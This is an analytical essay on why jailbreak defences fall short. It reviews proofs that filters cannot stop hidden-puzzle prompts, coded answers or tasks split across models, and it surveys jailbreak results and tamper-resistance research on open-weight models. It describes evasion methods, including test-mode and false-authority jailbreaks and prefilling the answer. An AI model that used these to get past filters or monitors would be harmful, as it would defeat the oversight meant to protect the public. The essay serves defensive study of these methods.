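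Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without making the attack impossible. If the developer puts a safety instruction before every conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system writes n answers and picks the best-behaved, the prompt has to grow by only ln(n)/β. In a conversation, the model's refusals also help the defender, since each one makes further refusals more likely.

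Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the theory's "bad component" from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text to prompt the safety-trained model. That model began behaving badly after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. But they tested only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving weapons advice.

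The theorem requires α to be above zero, which is realistic for anything the model has learned, because the usual training objective never reduces a probability to zero. The theorem does not apply to knowledge the model never had, which is an argument for removing dangerous material before training. It also concerns only the next sentence, so it does not show that an attacker can get a long and accurate set of instructions. Finally, it covers only the model, not any classifiers or account monitoring around it.

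### Judging an answer by its content

A developer could respond by adding a filter that checks the answers, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that such a filter also has limits. They start from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Therefore, if a model can write any program, no filter can correctly sort all of its output into malware and harmless code.

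The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Antivirus software is subject to the same theoretical limit and still catches much malware. A filter can also block any program it cannot analyse, if the developer accepts the false positives.

Another proof covers texts of limited length. If a filter permits some answers and forbids others, there is always a reversible code that turns some forbidden answer into a permitted one. If the model can write in any code the user chooses, and the filter sees only the answer, the filter cannot tell whether "the train leaves at nine" is an ordinary sentence or a forbidden message in code. It would have to block every answer to be certain of stopping every forbidden message.

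The proof by Glukhov and colleagues reaches a strong conclusion, but it depends on strong assumptions. Models make mistakes when they write in a cipher, and the disguises that attackers tried on Claude Opus 4 made its answers much less accurate. Anthropic's exchange classifier also reads the question as well as the answer, and the question is where the user would normally set up the cipher. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover a filter that sees both. But they add that a question can contain a program for encoding the answer, and that the filter may have to run the program to find out what it does.

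### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a prompt filter that uses much less computing than the model and has no access to the model's internals. A filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The solver has to compute

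r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this t times. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not help. The maker knows the primes and can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

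For example, if n = 77 (7 × 11), r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker can reach the same answer faster by using the factors to calculate (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a very large t, this shortcut still takes only moments, while the maker can choose t to make the squarings take as long as they like.

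In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. A language model writes by making a random choice at each word. Encrypted data also looks random, so the attacker can use it to make those choices, and the resulting text reads like any other prompt. A model with enough time can recover the data, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A faster, weaker filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one unless it can break the puzzle.

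The proof's weakness is that it relies on a model Ball and colleagues built to search for hidden puzzles and follow any instructions it finds in them, behaviour they themselves call contrived. It shows that no low-compute filter of this kind works for every possible model, which leaves open whether one could work for Claude or GPT. They answer this objection by pointing to a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that people had dismissed as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. A closer parallel may be existing attacks that use a language or cipher the model can interpret better than its monitor can.

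Two variants defeat much stronger filters, but they assume that the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for which it holds the matching secret. In either case, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the harmful prompts. These assumptions fit a model with a planted back door better than one that a stranger has jailbroken.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on answers can fail even when it is more powerful than the model. This happens when the harm lies in real-world consequences that neither the model nor the filter can check beforehand, as with a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. This result matters less for jailbreaks, because an attacker who wants instructions must be able to read them.

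### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 assumption about how hard it is to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Under the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. The proofs by Ball and colleagues also depend on some problems being hard, so the refutation might seem to threaten them.

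It does not. They assume that time-lock puzzles, one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption exist, and none of their theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new method is also still slow. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as roughly

2^( O( n · log log n / √(log n) ) )

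This grows much faster than any fixed power of n, and cryptography only needs to rule out attacks whose running time grows like a fixed power. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for several other famous hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. An attacker could also translate factoring n into 3-SAT, but the new method would then be slower than existing factoring methods.

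Other recent results come closer. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) concerns RSA keys, which are also products of two secret primes. It reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, so a puzzle maker can choose a larger n.

A large quantum computer would be a bigger threat, because it could factor an n of any size. Cryptographers have therefore built time-lock puzzles on a version of another problem, Learning With Errors, which they hope quantum computers cannot solve. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a much faster quantum method for some structured versions of that problem. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, writes that the generic version apparently remains unbroken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that some of Anthropic's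 other findings strengthen the case for systems without that structure.

One small part of the argument would hold even if all of these assumptions failed. An attacker who shares a random key with the model can hide a single harmful prompt from any filter, however powerful, if the key is as long as the prompt and is used only once.

### Splitting a task across requests and models

An attacker who splits up a task may not need to hide anything. Glukhov and colleagues point out that ransomware consists of functions that can each be harmless.

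Even a system that can give only two answers still leaks information, because one answer can stand for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits a character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, which a provider would have a good chance of noticing. Splitting a task into a few large parts takes far fewer requests, but the attacker has to know how the parts fit together. Someone who can get only single letters from a model learns nothing, because putting the letters in order requires knowing the text already. Splitting tasks therefore helps experts more than novices.

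A second model can supply some of the missing skill. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the hard but harmless part of a task to a frontier model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that seldom refused. In one experiment, the goal was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. The table shows the percentage of 300 such tasks that succeeded. Claude 3 Opus alone scored zero. For each weak model working alone, the table gives the better result of two methods.

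| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 31.3 |

Llama 2 70B improved greatly, but Mixtral gained only six points. Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, helped Llama 2 70B nearly as much as Opus did, so restricting only the best model would have achieved little on tasks of this difficulty. Jones and colleagues expect combinations to become more dangerous as both kinds of model improve. They used GPT-4 to grade the code and Claude to write the tasks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences.

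Nobody jailbroke Claude in this experiment. It received an ordinary programming request and gave an ordinary answer, so even a perfect classifier would not have blocked that conversation. The harmful instruction appeared only in the conversation with the other model, which could have been running on the attacker's own computer. A provider that compares conversations across accounts may connect several parts of a project, but only those sent to its own systems.

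### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers have struggled with a similar problem in image recognition since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture, such as by labelling a school bus an ostrich. Many proposed defences failed soon after publication. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partially.

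Most progress has come from adversarial training. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. Without an attack, the best classifiers score close to 100% on that set. They projected that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90% with further scaling. People also scored about 90% on attacked images, partly because some no longer clearly showed the original object.

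The comparison with jailbreaks is loose. The image tests limit how far an attacker may change each pixel, whereas a jailbreaker can write anything. But the image attackers usually have the model's weights and unlimited attempts, and a chat service can withhold both. A decade of failure is also weaker evidence of impossibility than it used to be, now that AI has overturned a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years. Still, the image problem is simpler to state and easier to measure, and many capable people have worked on it without finding a complete solution.

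### Which replies answer which result

Defenders of safeguards have three main replies. First, the proofs rule out perfect prevention but show little about whether safeguards can make attacks harder. Second, most of the proofs don't cover monitoring and identity checks. Third, stronger filters leave attackers with fewer options. How well each reply works depends on which impossibility proof it is answering.

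| Result | Only perfection is ruled out | Monitoring and identity checks | Stronger filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long prompt draws out rare behaviour | Partly: the prompt may be short but hard to find | Holds | Holds: the proof covers the model alone |
| No filter can judge every program | Holds | Holds | Partly: fewer mistakes, but never none |
| A coded answer gets past an output filter | Partly: writing in code costs accuracy | Holds | Holds if the filter also reads the question |
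| A hidden puzzle gets past a weaker filter | Fails: the puzzle is cheap to make | Partly: a later review has more time | Holds as the filter nears the model's strength |
| The model shares a secret with the attacker | Fails | Partly: identity checks limit who can try | Fails unless the filter can see inside the model |
| One provider receives all parts of a split task | Partly: the attacker must know how they fit | Partly: the provider may connect them | Fails for single conversations |
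| Different models receive the parts | Partly: the weak model must be able to finish the job | Mostly fails: no provider sees the whole | Fails |

The argument that jailbreaking takes too much effort is weaker against Wolf and colleagues' result because their prompts are only a few sentences long and easy to type. The effort lies in finding such a prompt without access to the model's weights, and their theorem does not measure that effort. An attacker who searches by trial and error may lose many accounts before finding one.

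A reviewer working from stored records has time to solve the hidden puzzle, which the attacker cannot make too hard because the model has to solve it too. But the reviewer would still need to know how the attacker had hidden the puzzle.

Probes also weaken this result, because they read the model's internal activity, while Ball and colleagues assume a filter that has no access to it. Once the model has decrypted a harmful request, that activity should contain some trace of it. Nobody has proved that a probe would detect the trace, and a model built to deceive might disguise the trace as well. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model, which fits developers' practice of combining trained refusals with outside filters.

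None of the replies does much to stop an attacker who splits a task between models from different companies. A developer could refuse more of the hard but harmless work, but most of its customers pay for that work. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models in combination with others and keep doing so after release, since a new model from any company could do the part of the task that an attacker's current models can't.

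## Models whose weights are published

An attacker who splits a task between models needs at least one that will do the harmful part. An open-weight model is an obvious choice because anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and change them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models.

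### Which safeguards survive a download

Someone who downloads a model has as much control over it as a thief who stole the weights. The developer cannot impose classifiers, review logs or close accounts, and the user can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, as researchers did with Llama 2. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, reports the same weakness in a version of DeepSeek's R1 and in three closed models that customers could fine-tune. The companies that run the closed models, however, can still screen the training examples or withdraw the service.

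The developer also cannot recall or repair a downloaded copy. In the earlier worked example of 200 attempts a year, a universal jailbreak that stayed open for 90 days raised the expected number of harmful events from 0.04 to 0.47. If nobody can ever close the jailbreak, the expected number is 200 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 1.8 events every year.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its successors

FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that three attacks requiring little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain.

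| Type of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that simulates a test mode | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

A jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on that model's successor. The jailbroken successor kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

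Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service, not on a downloaded copy of the model. The result is therefore better evidence of how little DeepSeek had done to prevent jailbreaks than of the risks of open weights in general, since a company can put classifiers around a model it hosts even if it also publishes the weights. DeepSeek could still block the public jailbreak on its own service, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

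Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when given ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI left the model's refusals in place and warns that its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

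In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts. Three months earlier, only Mythos Preview had managed this. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models, reaching step 17 on average while they reached step 28.5. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

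In August, Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to assess and strengthen the safeguards, and would keep the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Restricting those functions can work only if the published weights lack them. Otherwise, a user who can fine-tune the model has no need to apply for access.

The extra work did not stop simple attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have also found the model capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports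 that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security company Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The time gap between open-weight models and the frontier is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can use today's best abilities without safeguards. Estimates of the gap come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*.

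| Source | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking ability, open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | General ability, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | General ability, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

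Open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because some developers train on material that resembles public benchmarks. The estimates of hacking ability use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is still narrowing.

Open models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

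### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A user cannot switch off a safeguard that works by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered text. A list of suspicious terms flagged documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove.

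The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods that add protection after training withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

For someone with the right text, an attack of that size is cheap. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

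6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A single A100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 28 hours to train the model on 300 million tokens of text. Computing time rises in proportion to the model's size, but a well-funded group could still afford to train a much larger one. Collecting that much relevant text and knowing which of it to trust are probably harder, especially for a novice.

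Filtering has a more basic limit, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is in specialised papers that a developer can remove from the training data, whereas a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has already learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

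### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the attack fails. The training minimises

λ₁ · average over attacks A of T( A(θ) ) + λ₂ · K( θ )

- θ is the model's weights, and A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack.
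- T is high when the attacked model has regained the harmful ability.
- K is high when the model, before any attack, has lost ordinary abilities.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

In the original tests, TAR withstood many attacks, some of them thousands of steps long, but it reduced the models' general knowledge somewhat. The paper calls it the first method "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That claim covered only the paper's own evaluation, and later in 2024 Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues showed that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat TAR. Like other adversarial training, TAR trains a model to resist, on average, the attacks its developers thought to simulate, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying others in private. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* reported that methods applied after training had struggled to withstand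 more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

### Testing the worst version before release

OpenAI used a third approach for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The company assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tested what the model could do afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, which covers the gap that filtering leaves. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking competitions.

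Even this version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI considered both findings when it decided to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models is the weaker reason, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

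The test can justify publishing a model's weights by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities tested, an argument that developers of the strongest closed models can no longer make. If a model reaches the High threshold, the result is a reason to keep its weights private. A finding of inability also has to stay true for as long as copies of the model exist, while fine-tuning methods improve. OpenAI ran the test with its own training software and experts, which few attackers could match in 2025, but an attacker in 2028 may have better tools.

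### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models or restrict them too early. Google and OpenAI soon signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

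The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that open models let small businesses and universities use AI without paying the prices of frontier models, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and put downward pressure on prices. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026), thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power.

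The research argument for publishing weights is particularly strong for work on safeguards. Researchers developed circuit breakers and deeper refusal training on models from Meta and Mistral because they could change the weights, and AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research.

People disagree more about defence. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Attackers use open tools too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at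 hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

Both are right about some defenders. A platform with skilled engineers can make good use of an open model within hours, but most hospitals have to wait for a supplier to fix their software.

### Whether a condition on closed models achieves anything

If an open model with similar abilities appears within months, a safeguard on a closed model can only delay misuse. In cybersecurity, that delay gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, and the Glasswing partners' first two months of work fit well within the gap AISI measured. This helps only if the fixes are installed, and the extra work falls on people who are already busy. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes security teams under strain after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October.

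A delay of a few months helps much less in biology. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. If that is right, strict safeguards on Claude or GPT protect the public only until a comparable open model appears, unless its developer has removed the dangerous knowledge. The condition on closed models is then less effective in the field where developers apply it most strictly. This is a reason to extend the condition to open models, though someone who doubts that open models can be controlled could also use it to argue for relaxing the rules on closed ones.

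### Whether open models should meet the same condition

Anthropic opposes a ban on open models. It wants testing before release to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt. Hedlin thinks open models will probably need different rules, because users can change the weights and developers cannot recall them.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because both kinds of model could face the same limit on risk, though the tests would have to differ. Testers can attack a closed model with its classifiers running. For an open model, they should assume that the safeguards are gone and fine-tune the model as OpenAI did. With today's methods, a model as capable as Mythos 5 would almost certainly fail the open-model test, so a common limit would in practice keep the strongest models closed. Supporters of openness can fairly object that this amounts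 to a ban on open frontier models. Defenders of the limit can reply that the ban would follow from the test results and would end if filtering or tamper resistance improved enough.

Enforcement is harder because American law has little power over a Chinese developer. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls help only at certain chokepoints once weights are public. The order that took Fable 5 offline in one evening would have no effect on GLM-5.3. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.

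Hedlin argues that the United States should build strong open models of its own, partly to make such an agreement easier. If China were the only country publishing frontier weights, an American proposal to restrict them could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. Hedlin suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. The money would reward safer models, but they would have to meet the safety standard even after hostile fine-tuning, and no method has yet achieved this for the most capable models.
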